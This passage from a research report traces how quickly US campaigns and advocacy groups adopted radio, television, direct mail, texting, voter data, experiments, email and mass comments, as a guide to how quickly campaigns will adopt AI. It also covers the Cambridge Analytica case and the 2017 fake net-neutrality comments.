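Audience reach is a less objective starting point than it sounds, because sources disagree on the share of households that had a television in 1952. The Census Bureau counts 15.3 million households with a set. *National TV Household Penetration Trends* (2022), from the broadcasters' trade association TVB, lists 43 million households in the country in 1950 and 47.6 million in 1955, which suggests about 45 million in 1952. Together, these figures put the share at about 34 percent, while Diamond puts it at about 40 percent.

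The highest figure, 52.9 percent, comes from the manufacturers' statistics in the Early Television Museum's *Estimated U.S. TV Sets and Stations*. It is a year-end figure, several months later than the Census Bureau's count, and sales were booming at the time. The manufacturers also seem to have divided the number of sets by the same 46 million homes every year. A family's second set, or a set in a bar, would therefore count as another home with television. The Census Bureau's series is the better guide, and it shows television passing half of households in 1954, two years after the Eisenhower spots.

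Ownership still understates the audience. A national survey in 1952 found that 53 percent of people had seen at least one political program on television, though only 40 percent of homes had a set when the campaign began. About 62 percent of households in the populous Northeast could receive television, but only fifteen states had more than half their population within range of a signal. A candidate in New York could sensibly buy television time years before a candidate in much of the South, so a single national start date will make some campaigns look slow when they had no television audience to reach.

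This helps explain the slower start in congressional races. Chester reports a study by Irving Merrill of 20 Senate contests in 1952, all in states that had television. Spending on television was around $2,500 each in eleven contests, $12,500 in four, $27,500 in three and $37,500 in two. The total is about $235,000, less than Eisenhower spent on his election-eve program.

Two years later Senator Paul Douglas of Illinois used more than ten hours of television in his reelection campaign, about half of it in spots. In a New Jersey House race the same year, the Democrat Harrison Williams hired an advertising man to run his television campaign, while his Republican opponent didn't use television. These are single cases, and Chester doesn't report how many House candidates used television, so they don't show when a majority did.

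### Direct mail, 1946 to the 1980s

Direct mail had an audience from the start, because voters already had postal addresses. Businesses had long sent out catalogues, but every customer got the same one. *Empire of Direct Mail* (Moriyama, 2022) describes how American advertisers learned after the Second World War to pick likely buyers from a list and write to each group about its own interests. Progress was slow at first. The advertiser Lester Wunderman recalled that mailing lists in the 1940s held little information about customers except their names.

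By 1946 a vendor was already selling fundraising by mail to political causes. Harold Oram, a New York fundraiser for refugee relief and liberal groups, told a client in May 1947 that he had raised about $775,000 since January 1946, $475,000 of it from mailings.

Republicans began to explore political mail during the 1950s, according to Moriyama, but asking in person remained the most reliable way to raise money. In 1962 the Republican National Committee started a program to raise money from small donors by mail. It raised $500,000 in its first year and more than $1.2 million in 1963, or 45 percent of the money available to the committee. In 1964 Barry Goldwater's presidential campaign sent 15 million letters. About 650,000 people gave money, compared with about 40,000 individual donations to Nixon's campaign in 1960, and mail brought in almost a third of Goldwater's funds.

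Richard Viguerie, the best-known name in political mail, started his company after Goldwater lost. He had been raising money for a conservative youth group and had turned entirely to marketing and fundraising in mid-1963, as he recalls in American Experience's *Interview with Richard Viguerie, Conservative Activist*. The clerk of the House of Representatives kept files on everyone who had given Goldwater $50 or more. The public could read the files but not photocopy them, so Viguerie and several women he had hired copied 12,500 names and addresses by hand.

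By the late 1970s his company had 300 employees, kept about 15 million names on magnetic tape and grossed more than $15 million a year. It raised money for conservative candidates and for campaigns on single issues such as abortion, gun control and the Panama Canal treaties. Moriyama argues that by the 1980s mail fundraisers had helped build the conservative coalition by financing its organizations and shaping its agenda.

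Viguerie has claimed that he pioneered political direct mail and that almost nobody else saw its potential. Moriyama disagrees, pointing out that other conservatives, moderate Republicans and some Democrats were also sending fundraising letters in the mid-1960s. By 1967 the Republican National Committee was raising 82 percent of its money by mail. Impactive, a campaign software company, credits George McGovern's 1972 presidential campaign with creating unsolicited political mail, but that was eight years after Goldwater's 15 million letters. Starting the clock with Viguerie's list or McGovern's campaign would put the start after the Republican Party had already adopted direct mail.

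One likely reason 16 years passed between Oram's mailings and the Republican committee's program is that mail was still hard to use. Oram's staff typed names on index cards, and the Post Office didn't introduce zip codes, which made it much easier to sort and select addresses, until 1963. But the Republican program had started a year earlier, so zip codes can't fully explain the delay. Parties also needed small donors less while a few rich people and companies paid for most campaigns. Moriyama notes that raising money became more urgent as both parties spent more on advertising, particularly expensive television spots. The spread of television therefore probably sped up the spread of direct mail.

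The Democrats were slower still, although McGovern and Eugene McCarthy had taken an interest in mail by the end of the 1960s. Forty years after the Goldwater campaign, Viguerie said in NonProfit PRO's *Political Direct Marketing 2004* (2004) that the left had "certainly caught up." His remark is only an impression, and he chaired a direct mail firm, which gave him a commercial reason to alarm Republicans.

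### Texting, 1992 to 2020

Texting is the least documented of the four. The dates usually cited for its adoption come from famous episodes, which are weak evidence of how many campaigns were texting at the time.

An engineer in Britain sent the first text message in December 1992. In August 2008 Barack Obama's presidential campaign announced by text message that Joe Biden would be his running mate. By then a large majority of American adults had mobile phones, so a lack of audience cannot explain why most campaigns were not yet texting voters. Obama's supporters had signed up for the message, so the technique was closer to an email list than to a phone bank.

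Texting strangers required a different product, and by the 2016 election volunteers for Bernie Sanders were using one called Hustle. It let one person send a prepared message to many voters, one at a time, and answer those who replied. In July 2020 Impactive said volunteers could use Hustle and GetThru to send thousands of unrequested texts a day. It also said these texts had a much higher response rate than phone calls, but gave no figures.

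By most accounts, campaigns texted voters on a huge scale that year, when the pandemic kept many canvassers at home. But Impactive's post is evidence of what campaigns could buy, not of how many did. The company also had an interest in making newer methods look effective.

### The lags side by side

The table gives lags in whole years. A negative lag means that campaigns were using the tool heavily before the starting point arrived.

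| Tool and the use timed | Starting point | Year | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio, 1928 presidential campaigns | First scheduled broadcast | 1920 | 8 |
| | First commercial program | 1922 | 6 |
| | A quarter of households have a set | About 1927 | 1 |
| | Half of households have a set | About 1931 | -3 |
| Television, 1952 Eisenhower spots | First long-distance broadcast | 1927 | 25 |
| | First commercial licenses | 1941 | 11 |
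| | An agency offers spots to a candidate | 1948 | 4 |
| | A quarter of households have a set | About 1951 | 1 |
| | Half of households have a set | About 1954 | -2 |
| Direct mail, 1964 Goldwater campaign | A fundraiser sells it to causes | 1946 or earlier | 18 or more |
| | Zip codes introduced | 1963 | 1 |
| Texting, 2020 campaigns | First text message | 1992 | 28 |
| | Most adults have a mobile phone | Before 2008 | More than 12 |
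| | Volunteer texting platform in use | 2016 or earlier | 4 or more |

Television took three times as long as radio to become a major campaign tool if the clock starts at the first broadcast, but equally long if it starts in the year when a quarter of households had a set. Each became a major tool at the first presidential election after its audience passed that mark. At the election before that, only about 5 percent of households had a set in the case of radio, and at most 3 percent in the case of television.

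The threshold of a quarter is arbitrary, though. It fits the figures for these two cases, but presidential elections come only every four years, so the match could easily be luck. The table does support the weaker claim that much of the long wait for radio and television was a wait for voters to buy sets.

### Where to start the clock for AI

Campaigns using AI don't have to wait for voters to get a new device, because voters can already receive an email that a chatbot drafted or a video that a model generated. Chatbots also had hundreds of millions of users before campaigns spent much on AI, so many campaign workers could have learned to use them at home. Starting the clock for radio in 1920, when it had 100 listeners, and for AI in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, would compare a medium with almost no audience to a product that was useful on its first day.

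The fairest starting point for an AI ability is therefore the date when a campaign could first buy a working version of it. For an older tool, the matching date is when campaigns could both buy it and reach a useful share of voters with it. By that standard, the lag was about one year for radio and for television. For direct mail it was 16 to 18 years, depending on whether the clock stops at the Republican committee's program or at Goldwater's campaign. For texting it was at least four years if the clock starts with the volunteer platforms.

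Starting the clock late makes campaigns look faster than they were. By the time a tool is on sale and has an audience, the most eager campaigns may already be using it, as they were with radio in 1924. The date when a specialist political vendor appears is especially unreliable, because firms enter a market when they expect customers. Hustle appeared in the 2016 campaign partly because campaigns wanted to text. The date when any buyer can get the tool is a better starting point, because political demand has little influence on it.

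Direct mail gives a reason to doubt that AI will spread as quickly as radio did once radio had an audience. Direct mail had its audience and at least one capable vendor by 1946, yet the Republican National Committee didn't launch its small-donor program until 1962. Direct mail also resembles AI more than broadcasting does in one important way, because both are used to produce and target messages sent through channels voters already have. But Oram's method required a room full of typed cards and people to maintain them, while a campaign worker can try a chatbot in a minute.

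Each AI ability also needs its own start date. ChatGPT's release is a sensible one for drafting fundraising emails but too early for realistic video or a convincing telephone voice, just as 1941 is too early for the television spot. Because of the election calendar, even eager buyers will show a lag of about two years for any tool released just before an election.

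## Having a tool and using it well, tested on voter data and message testing

Campaigns can own a tool for years before most of them use it well. This happened with databases that score every voter and with experiments that measure which messages work. Both require staff who understand statistics, so they are good precedents for the more demanding uses of AI, but less so for asking a chatbot to draft a letter, which takes almost no training.

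### How a campaign scores voters

Every American state except North Dakota keeps a list of its registered voters, known as a voter file. It shows each person's name, address and which past elections they voted in, but not whom they voted for. Some states also record party or race. Parties and data firms clean the list and add census figures for the neighborhood, local results from past elections, and newer phone numbers from commercial data sellers. They also add what voters have told canvassers, and who has donated or volunteered.

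An analyst then uses people whose behavior is known to predict everyone else's. For a turnout score, the analyst takes a past election and finds the formula that best predicts who voted in it from what the file held beforehand. An invented formula with only two facts about each voter might be:

turnout score = 100 ÷ (1 + e^(−s))

s = −2 + 2 × (voted in the last midterm) + 1 × (voted in the last presidential election)

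Each item in parentheses equals 1 if true and 0 if false. Someone who voted in both elections scores 73, or a 73 percent chance of voting next time. Someone who voted only in the presidential election scores 27, and someone who skipped both scores 12. Campaigns used to count how many of the last four general elections a person had voted in. A person's full voting history explains about a third more of the variation in turnout than that count does, according to *Political Campaigns and Big Data* (Nickerson and Rogers, 2014).

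Support is harder to score because the ballot is secret. The campaign asks a sample of voters whom they prefer, then looks for other voters who resemble its supporters. Of 100 people with a support score of 70, about 70 should prefer the candidate. Similarly, 100 people with a score of 50 could be 50 firm supporters and 50 firm opponents whom the model can't tell apart, so the score doesn't mean that a voter is undecided. A campaign that sends persuasive mail to everyone near 50 may waste much of it.

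A campaign that uses scores well saves money. Nickerson and Rogers imagine a phone bank that charges $4 per completed call and raises $10 per call on average, although 60 percent of people give nothing. The campaign clears $600 from 100 calls. If it used a score to skip half of the people who would give nothing, it would raise the same $1,000 from 70 calls and clear $720.

Little of this depends on knowing what voters buy. Eitan Hersh (2015), in *Hacking the Electorate*, argues that campaigns learn about voters mainly from records that governments keep and make public. States collect different records, so campaigns perceive voters differently from state to state, which affects whom they mobilize. Nickerson and Rogers found that most consumer data added nothing to a model that already included past behavior. Nickerson had directed experiments for Barack Obama's 2012 campaign and Rogers had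 co-founded a group that tests Democratic campaign methods, so they had no obvious reason to play down how useful campaign data is. Hersh also told MIT Technology Review that the data works better for reminding likely voters to vote than for finding people who might change their minds.

### From national parties to House campaigns

According to Bankston (2023), *Campaign Strategy in an Age of Information Abundance*, the Republican National Committee began helping with computerized voter lists in 1966, about two decades before the Democratic National Committee urged its state parties to build their own. In the 1980s and 1990s, consultants combined polls with census data to target whole neighborhoods, which they gave nicknames such as "Pools & Patios." The Republicans set up a national database, Voter Vault, in 1995, mainly to support fundraising by mail. By the early 2000s it had about 175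 million records, some with added commercial data, and George W. Bush's 2004 campaign relied on it heavily to choose individual voters to contact.

The DNC's first national voter database, commonly called Demzilla, came out in 2004. Many state parties didn't take part, the data was full of errors, and the DNC abandoned the database after the election. Its replacement, VoteBuilder, came out in 2006 with software from the firm Voter Activation Network, and nearly every state party had joined by 2008.

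Better software only partly explains why the second attempt succeeded. About half the states had once kept their voter lists on paper in local offices. The federal Help America Vote Act of 2002 required each state to build a single computerized list by 2006, so VoteBuilder started with much better data than Demzilla had.

People also carried methods from one campaign to the next. Bankston draws on two books by the communication scholar Daniel Kreiss, who interviewed presidential campaign staff. Kreiss traced the Democrats' investment in shared technology to Howard Dean's failed 2004 campaign. Obama's 2008 campaign built on that work, and his 2012 campaign added a system called Narwhal, which combined data from canvassing, fundraising and the internet. Veterans of both Obama campaigns then founded firms that served smaller campaigns.

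The Republicans lost their early lead. Republican campaigns could export lists from Voter Vault but couldn't add what they learned from talking to voters. Democrats were adding that information to their voter data by 2008. Even in 2014 the Republican Party had nothing comparable, and many of its candidates bought data from competing firms instead.

To see which tools reached ordinary campaigns, Bankston used spending records from about 2,500 major-party House candidates between 2006 and 2018 to compare spending on individual voter data and on polls. From 2014, Democrats put more of their data budgets into individual records than into polls, while Republicans still favored polls in 2018. Price probably doesn't explain the Republicans' choice, because the median payment was about $750 for voter data and $11,000 for a poll.

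Republicans did not necessarily choose badly, either. In a Wisconsin House race in 2018, the Democrat Randy Bryce spent about a quarter of his data budget on individual records, compared with 6.5 percent for his Republican opponent, Bryan Steil. The district leaned Republican and Steil won by more than 10 points, so better data would probably not have won Bryce the seat.

### Experiments on turnout and persuasion

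Scores help a campaign decide whom to contact, but they don't show whether contact works. In 1998 the political scientists Alan Gerber and Donald Green tested this on 29,380 registered voters in New Haven, Connecticut. They randomly assigned people to receive a visit, up to three mailings, a 30-second phone call, some combination of these, or nothing, so the groups should have been alike in other ways. After the election, Gerber and Green checked who had voted.

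Many people weren't home when canvassers came. Those who answer the door tend to be older and to vote more often anyway, so comparing only them with everyone else would be misleading. Researchers can instead compare everyone assigned a visit with everyone assigned none, then divide the difference in turnout by the share of people reached. For example, if canvassers reached 30 percent of their list and turnout across the whole list was 2.6 points higher than in the group assigned no visit, the effect on those reached would be 2.6 ÷ 0.3, or about 8.7 points.

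Gerber and Green found that visits increased voter turnout by 8.7 points, according to J-PAL's *The Effects of Canvassing, Phone Calls, and Direct Mail on Voter Turnout*. Each mailing added only half a point, and phone calls had no detectable effect.

Another political scientist, Kosuke Imai, argued that the random assignment had failed and that the calls had in fact raised turnout. Gerber and Green (2005), in *Correction to Gerber and Green (2000), Replication of Disputed Findings*, admitted data-processing errors but said that correcting them did not change their main findings. *Getting Out the Vote*, by Bowers, Coppock and Colhoun, describes a later reanalysis by Bowers and a colleague. It found no sign that the randomization had failed, and visits again raised turnout more than calls did. The ranking of the methods is therefore more certain than the exact figure of 8.7 points.

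Campaigns were slow to run experiments of their own. The Democratic consultant Hal Malchow recalled in Campaigns & Elections' *Shop Talk* that in every presidential election year from 1992 to 2008 he urged the DNC to measure its work, and it almost always refused. Officials feared that leaving 10,000 voters uncontacted for comparison could make them lose the election. By the New Haven estimate, leaving 10,000 people out of one mailing would mean about 50 fewer votes, some of which would have gone to the opponent. Malchow thought consultants also feared learning that their services didn't work. Republicans were running tests by 2001 and 2002, though perhaps not very rigorous ones.

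On the Democratic side, unions and advocacy groups led. After the 2004 election, a political strategist at the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, began inviting other analysts to share research, according to InfluenceWatch. In 2007 these meetings became the Analyst Institute, the group Rogers co-founded.

One of its early experiments tested ways to turn union members against John McCain, the Republican candidate for president in 2008. The AFL-CIO sent Ohio members one of three mailings and sent a control group nothing (Issenberg, 2012). One mailing attacked McCain's economic policies, and another likened him to Bush. In the third, an old electrician and navy veteran called McCain a war hero but no friend of working families. Pollsters then interviewed about 1,000 people per mailing. McCain's support was around 38 percent among recipients of the first two mailings, almost the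 same as in the control group. Among those who received the veteran's message, it was 32 percent, 5.6 points below the control group.

If the control group was about as large as the others, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than four points. But the best of three results is more likely than the others to have benefited from luck, so the true effect was probably smaller than 5.6 points. The AFL-CIO made the veteran's message central to its mail nationwide.

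Groups could also run a good experiment and read too much into it. In 2010 EMILY's List, which supports Democratic women, tested two sets of mail for Robin Carnahan, a Senate candidate in Missouri. Her support was 38.3 percent among women who received attacks on her opponent, one point higher than among those who received comparisons of the two candidates. With 5,912 interviews split evenly among three groups, chance could easily produce a gap of up to three points, so the test didn't show which mail was better on average. The analysts then searched for types of voters whose support had shifted more, and found a rise of over 10 percent in one income band. Such searches can turn up a pattern by chance, so a careful analyst would test it again on new voters.

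### Choosing between two messages online

Testing is much easier online, where a campaign can count clicks within hours. In an A/B test, a campaign shows two versions of a message to randomly chosen groups and compares the results. Obama's campaign tested more versions at once in December 2007, combining four buttons with six pictures or videos on its sign-up page. About 13,000 visitors saw each of the 24 combinations. According to *Obama's $60 million dollar experiment* (Siroker, 2010), 8.26 percent of visitors who saw the original page signed up, compared with 11.6 percent of those who saw the best combination. Staff had strongly favored one of the videos, but every video did worse than every picture.

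The gap is far too large to be due to chance. The $60 million in the title is much less certain, because Siroker, who also sold testing software, assumed that the improvement lasted for the rest of the campaign and that each extra person who signed up gave $21, the average for everyone who signed up.

A simple email test shows how the choice works. Suppose a campaign has a million subscribers. It sends message A to 10,000 of them and message B to another 10,000, all chosen at random, and gets 60 donations from A and 90 from B. To check whether luck could explain the difference, the analyst calculates:

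z = (b − a) ÷ √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n + 1/n))

Here a and b are the shares of people who donated after each message, 0.006 and 0.009. The overall share, p, is 0.0075, and n is the 10,000 people in each group. The result, z, is about 2.5. If the messages were equally effective, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear less than 2 percent of the time. The campaign therefore sends B to the other 980,000 subscribers and can expect about 2,900 more donations than A would bring. An analyst should also compare the money raised, since B might attract more but smaller gifts.

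A small House campaign might have only 2,000 subscribers. If it sends each message to half of them and gets donations at the same rates, A brings in six donations and B brings in nine. Then z is about 0.8, and equally good messages would produce a gap at least that large more than 40 percent of the time. The campaign also has nobody left to send the winner to. Testing software was available for as little as $19, according to Entrepreneur's *Web Startup Scores $28 Million to Simplify A/B Testing*, but small campaigns couldn't buy a bigger audience.

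By 2012 Obama's campaign had about 20 email writers and often tested 18 versions of an email before choosing one. Most of the $690 million it raised online came from fundraising emails, according to Bloomberg Businessweek (2012). Staff bet on which version would win and were usually wrong. One winning subject line, "I will be outspent," raised more than $2.6 million. The campaign's forecasting model had projected $2.5 million for it and $545,000 for "Thankful every day," according to the Harvard Gazette.

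### Cambridge Analytica

The consulting firm Cambridge Analytica became famous for using psychological profiles to target voters, but nobody has shown that it was good at this. It acquired data on about 87 million Facebook users, harvested under false pretenses, and built the profiles from it. *Testimony of Dr Aleksandr Kogan* (2018), by the researcher behind the app that collected the data, dates the project to the summer of 2014. The firm later worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign.

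The method could win votes only if the pages that people liked on Facebook predicted their personalities and the firm could match those people to actual voters. Ads written for a personality type also had to persuade people better than ordinary ads, by enough to beat what a campaign could already do with a voter file. A randomized experiment could have tested the claim about ads, but no published experiment shows that the firm's ads worked this way.

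Hersh told the Senate that using Facebook likes to target ads effectively "strikes me as implausible" (Mcneil, *Did Cambridge Analytica sway the election?*, 2018). Kogan said there was "almost no chance" that the data had helped campaigns in 2016 (Broadband Breakfast, *Technologist at Heart of Cambridge Analytica Privacy Scandal Defends Himself*, 2018), but he was defending his own conduct, so his word alone is weak evidence. The ads may still have had an effect too small to detect, and users' privacy was violated whether or not the ads worked.

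Obama's operation also received more credit than anyone could verify. Asked whether the value of big data to a campaign could be quantified, Nickerson told The Intercept (2015) that "the answer is 'no.'" Obama had led Mitt Romney for almost the entire 2012 race and might have won without big data. His staff did have experiments showing that some emails and web pages worked better than others.

A forecaster who counted Cambridge Analytica as an adopter would record a lag of two years or less between the data and its use in a presidential campaign. That is a reasonable estimate for first use, but it does not show whether the data was used well. News of AI persuasion calls for similar caution, because a vendor's description of its product can spread long before anyone tests it.

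### How long skilled use took to spread

The table starts each clock at an early skilled use and stops it when the method had become ordinary practice beyond the best-funded campaigns.

| Method and group | Clock starts | Skilled use beyond the best-funded campaigns | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter data, House Democrats | 2004, Bush campaign | 2014 at the earliest | 10 or more |
| Voter data, House Republicans | 2004, Bush campaign | Not by 2018 | More than 14 |
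| Field experiments, candidates' own campaigns | 1998, New Haven | Still rare after 2008 | More than 10 |
| Online A/B tests, congressional campaigns | 2007, Obama campaign | Not by 2014 | More than 6 |

The dates for voter data are based on how campaigns divided their budgets, which shows their priorities more than their skill. The last row is based on Jessica Baldwin-Philippi's interviews with congressional staff between 2010 and 2014, as Bankston summarizes them. Except in a few rich Senate campaigns, staff watched web traffic and email responses but used them informally. The evidence on experiments is Malchow's remark that campaigns still did not run them, though they were common among nonprofits and advocacy groups.

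Polling, an older service that also depends on experts, took even longer to spread. A House candidate first commissioned a poll in 1946, but only about 15 percent of House candidates hired a pollster in 1984. The share reached 46 percent in 1992 and passed half around the end of the century, after personal computers had made polls cheaper.

Nickerson and Rogers thought the biggest obstacle to using voter data was a shortage of trained people. Few consultants had statistical training, and few managers could judge an analyst's work. Undergraduates learn most of the techniques, but a slightly less capable analyst could produce scores barely better than the old rules of thumb, and an untrained manager might not notice.

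Ordinary campaigns got around the skill shortage by buying the work of outside analysts. A House campaign could open VoteBuilder and use scores the analysts had already calculated, even if no one on its staff could build a model. Under this report's definitions, that is routine use, and it becomes skilled use only if the staff also know when to distrust a score.

### What campaigns lost when they closed

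Researchers running turnout experiments can't count who voted until states update their voter files, often in December, and by then the campaign that paid for the experiment has usually closed. Because only later campaigns can use the results, candidates had little reason to pay for these experiments, while unions and nonprofits that would still exist at the next election had good reason to.

Campaigns also lost data. Before Democrats had a shared database, their campaigns had to piece their data together from scratch every cycle. After John Kerry lost the 2004 presidential election, his campaign's data system collapsed along with Demzilla, and Democrats had to start again. In 2012 Romney's campaign built its own system, ORCA, to rival Narwhal. Staff made little use of it before election day, when it failed completely, leaving them no time to fix it.

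Nobody has measured how much knowledge campaigns lost this way, but some of it stayed with people who kept working in politics. Nickerson advised the Analyst Institute from 2007 to 2013, ran experiments for Obama in 2012 and played a similar role for Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, according to Focus for Democracy's *David Nickerson*. Even a permanent organization can lose its lead. The Republican National Committee stayed open throughout, yet its database went from the best in American politics to well behind its rival's within about four years.

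Some knowledge also goes out of date even when a campaign keeps its staff. Obama's email team found that a winning style stopped working once its novelty wore off, so they had to keep testing. A campaign that copied their best subject lines two years later without also copying their testing would probably have gotten much weaker results.

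## How advocacy groups adopt, tested on email, petitions and mass comments

When email arrived, advocacy groups' existing habits seem to have slowed adoption more than their extra time sped it up. Most groups outlast elections, so they have more time than campaigns to try new tools and should adopt them faster. But a thirty-year-old group also has departments, budgets and habits built around its older tools, and a new campaign has few of these.

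### MoveOn and the groups built around email

MoveOn started in September 1998 as an online petition. Two California software entrepreneurs, Joan Blades and Wes Boyd, asked Congress to censure President Bill Clinton over his affair with a White House intern and then move on to other business. An online petition shows officials how many people share a view and collects the email addresses of people willing to act on it. MoveOn kept writing to its signers about other causes and became one of the best-known liberal groups in the country.

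Karpf (2009), a political scientist and longtime organizer, studied how MoveOn operated, using its website, its emails and interviews with leading figures. Since the 1970s, professional single-issue groups had dominated American advocacy. Their members were generally people who sent an annual check, often in response to direct mail. MoveOn counted everyone on its email list as a member. Adding a name cost almost nothing, and the group could ask the same person for a signature one week and twenty dollars the next. Groups like MoveOn also tracked which messages people opened and ran A/B tests on their lists.

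Karpf calls this change in membership and fundraising the MoveOn effect. The term does not refer to whether MoveOn wins its fights. He told The Journalist's Resource that older organizations such as the Sierra Club, the Environmental Defense Fund and the American Civil Liberties Union were not leading the innovation. In Nonprofit Quarterly, he argued that the internet had changed the organizations themselves. Some writers at the time thought it let people organize without organizations, and others thought it had not changed the basics of politics.

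The older groups used email, and some invested heavily in online activism. Most of them were probably using email routinely within a few years. But they were slow to reorganize around it, which would have meant rethinking who counted as a member and where their money came from.

Conservatives repeatedly tried to build equivalents of MoveOn and failed, as Karpf describes in *The MoveOn Effect*. He explains the partisan pattern by "outparty innovation incentives", the idea that the side out of power has more reason to try new tools. Direct mail fits this idea, since the Republican National Committee began its small-donor program while John F. Kennedy was president. Voter data fits less well, because Republicans spent eight years out of the White House after 2008 and still trailed the Democrats.

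### Replacement and conversion

Adoption by conversion happens when an existing organization changes how it works. Adoption by replacement happens when new organizations that use the tool from the start take members, money or attention from old ones that don't use it, whether or not the old ones close.

In a hypothetical example, 100 advocacy groups exist in 1998, none of them built around email. By 2008, 20 have reorganized around it, 50 carry on as before and 30 have closed, while 40 new groups have opened, all built around email. A researcher who counts the groups open in 2008 finds that 60 of 110 use the method and reports majority use within ten years. Another researcher, who follows the original 100, finds that only 20 changed and reports that majority use is a long way off. Both are right, but the first count is more useful for predicting how much email the public will receive, and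 the second for selling software to an established group such as the Sierra Club.

Replacement can also make an average lag look too short. A group founded with an email list has a lag of zero if the count starts at its founding, and a few dozen such zeros will hide how slowly the other groups adopted email. Measuring every group's lag from the date the tool went on sale avoids this.

Campaign figures combine adoption by new organizations with adoption by established ones. Nearly every challenger's campaign is a new organization, while incumbents and consultants carry habits over from the last race. Some of the growth in House candidates' websites probably came from newcomers who had a website from their first campaign. Campaign timelines are therefore a better guide to adoption by an advocacy group founded last year than by one founded in 1970.

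### Form letters and web forms

Advocacy groups also lobby officials, and this work is better documented. Before a US federal agency issues a rule, it normally publishes a proposal and invites anyone to comment. Marcum and Paine, who both used to answer public comments as federal employees, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that the agency has to consider the arguments, but the law doesn't require it to consider how many people made them.

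Groups send large numbers of comments anyway. In 2003 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than a million comments on a plan to let companies own more broadcast stations in the same market. *Rulemaking, Democracy, and Torrents of E-Mail* (Mendelson, 2011) reports that 99.9 percent of them opposed the plan and that the FCC went ahead. A later proposal to list the polar bear as a threatened species drew about 43,000 letters and postcards and 627,000 emails.

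In *The Case Against Mass E-mails*, Stuart Shulman studied messages that MoveOn's supporters sent to the Environmental Protection Agency about a 2004 rule on mercury. Most were exact copies of a two-sentence form letter or variations on a few broad complaints. He read the 1,000 longest messages that senders had altered, which should have been the most informative, and found very little the agency could use. Shulman explains that groups kept running mass email campaigns because they bring in publicity, money and new members, which can benefit the group even if the agency learns nothing.

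Mendelson, a law professor, thinks agencies are too quick to discount such comments. Many rules depend on value judgments, such as how much risk to health is tolerable, and she argues that large numbers of comments on such a question should at least make officials look again. Her argument is reasonable when the comments are real, but giving more weight to numbers also gives fake comments more influence.

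By April 2003 the Forest Service was considering whether to ignore duplicate emails sent through lobbying groups' web forms, according to Techdirt's *Lobbying By Form E-Mail Endangered* (2003). That was less than five years after MoveOn's first petition. Many congressional campaign sites still couldn't take donations in 2002, so the leading advocacy groups were ahead of the typical candidate. Because this compares leading groups with ordinary campaigns, it can't show that advocacy groups as a whole were faster.

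Judge-Lord found in *Why Do Agencies (Sometimes) Get So Much Mail?* that just 100 organizations had mobilized more than 80 percent of public comments. If a few dozen of them adopted a new tool, the flow of comments to agencies could change within a year while nearly every other advocacy group in the country worked as before.

The number of public comments was growing long before generative AI. Marcum and Paine counted published comments on regulations.gov, the website that most federal agencies use for rulemaking. The yearly average was about 46,000 from 2000 to 2007, 279,000 from 2008 to 2015, and 1.52 million from 2016 to 2025. The earliest figures are less reliable because agencies moved to the site gradually. The growth came from a few dockets (the public files for each proposal) that attracted enormous organized responses increasingly often, not from agencies opening more dockets. A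 forecaster who saw only the rise since 2022 might easily credit it to chatbots.

### The 2017 net neutrality comments

ACUS's *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021), a report for the federal body that studies how agencies work, separates three things that news stories often confuse. A mass comment campaign sends many copies of a letter, usually from people who agreed to sign it. A falsely attributed comment carries the name of someone who didn't send it. A computer-generated comment is one that software wrote. A single comment can fall into all three categories, but many fall into only one.

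The largest known case of false attribution involved no generative AI. In 2017 the FCC proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. The agency received more than 22 million comments, and the New York attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*).

Both sides benefited from fake comments. Broadband for America, an industry group whose members included AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments for repeal, or about 50 cents each. It also produced half a million fake letters to Congress. On the other side, one 19-year-old in California submitted nearly as many fake comments (more than 7.7 million) for keeping the rules, and investigators never traced the source of another 1.6 million.

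The industry group had hired six lead generators, companies that collect and sell people's contact details. The original plan was to attract real comments with prizes such as gift cards, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). Instead, the companies copied names and addresses they already held and claimed that those people had agreed to take part.

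For one part of the operation, Broadband for America hired a political consultancy, which hired a second company, which hired a small advertising firm, according to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”*. The advertising firm reported that more than 1.5 million people had agreed to comment, but none had. It took about 1.4 million of the names from records that hackers had stolen and dumped online in 2016, and most of the rest from an earlier FCC campaign.

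Internal documents showed that the broadband industry wanted to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for repeal. The attorney general criticized the organizers for ignoring warning signs but found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud. Three of the lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million, slightly more than the whole campaign had cost.

Comments cost 50 cents each, including the names, so writing the text can't have been a large part of the cost. Generative AI would have saved the organizers little money, but it would have let them vary the wording of every letter. Repeated wording is one of the easiest ways for an agency to spot an organized campaign.

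### AI and letters to regulators, 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for 17 million people around Los Angeles, voted 7 to 5 against rules to phase down gas heaters. It had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda draw fewer than ten. The comments came through CiviClick, a company that calls itself "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform." The Los Angeles Times broke the story, and Government Technology also ran it under the title *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

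That headline overstates the evidence on both AI and influence. According to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, the reporters could not establish how CiviClick had used AI, and its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, has since denied using it in this campaign. He confirmed that the company offers clients AI tools to personalize messages. A Sierra Club campaigner told Takemura he was highly skeptical of the denial.

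Agency staff contacted 172 of the named people to check whether they had written in. Of the five who replied, two confirmed their letters and three knew nothing about them. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of false letters could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. Staff also found several messages from one email address that appeared to come from different people, and a message thanking the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule his agency had written. These are good reasons to investigate, but they don't show how many of the 20,000 letters were false. Clevinger said CiviClick had contacted more than half a million people. If so, about 4 percent responded, which is possible without any faking.

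Matt Klink, the public affairs consultant who hired CiviClick, said the platform had made it easy for residents to speak to the board directly, and had boasted that it "made the ultimate difference." Insiders at the agency agreed that the emails almost certainly affected the vote. But nearly 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances. The margin was only two votes, so any of these might have been enough to decide the outcome.

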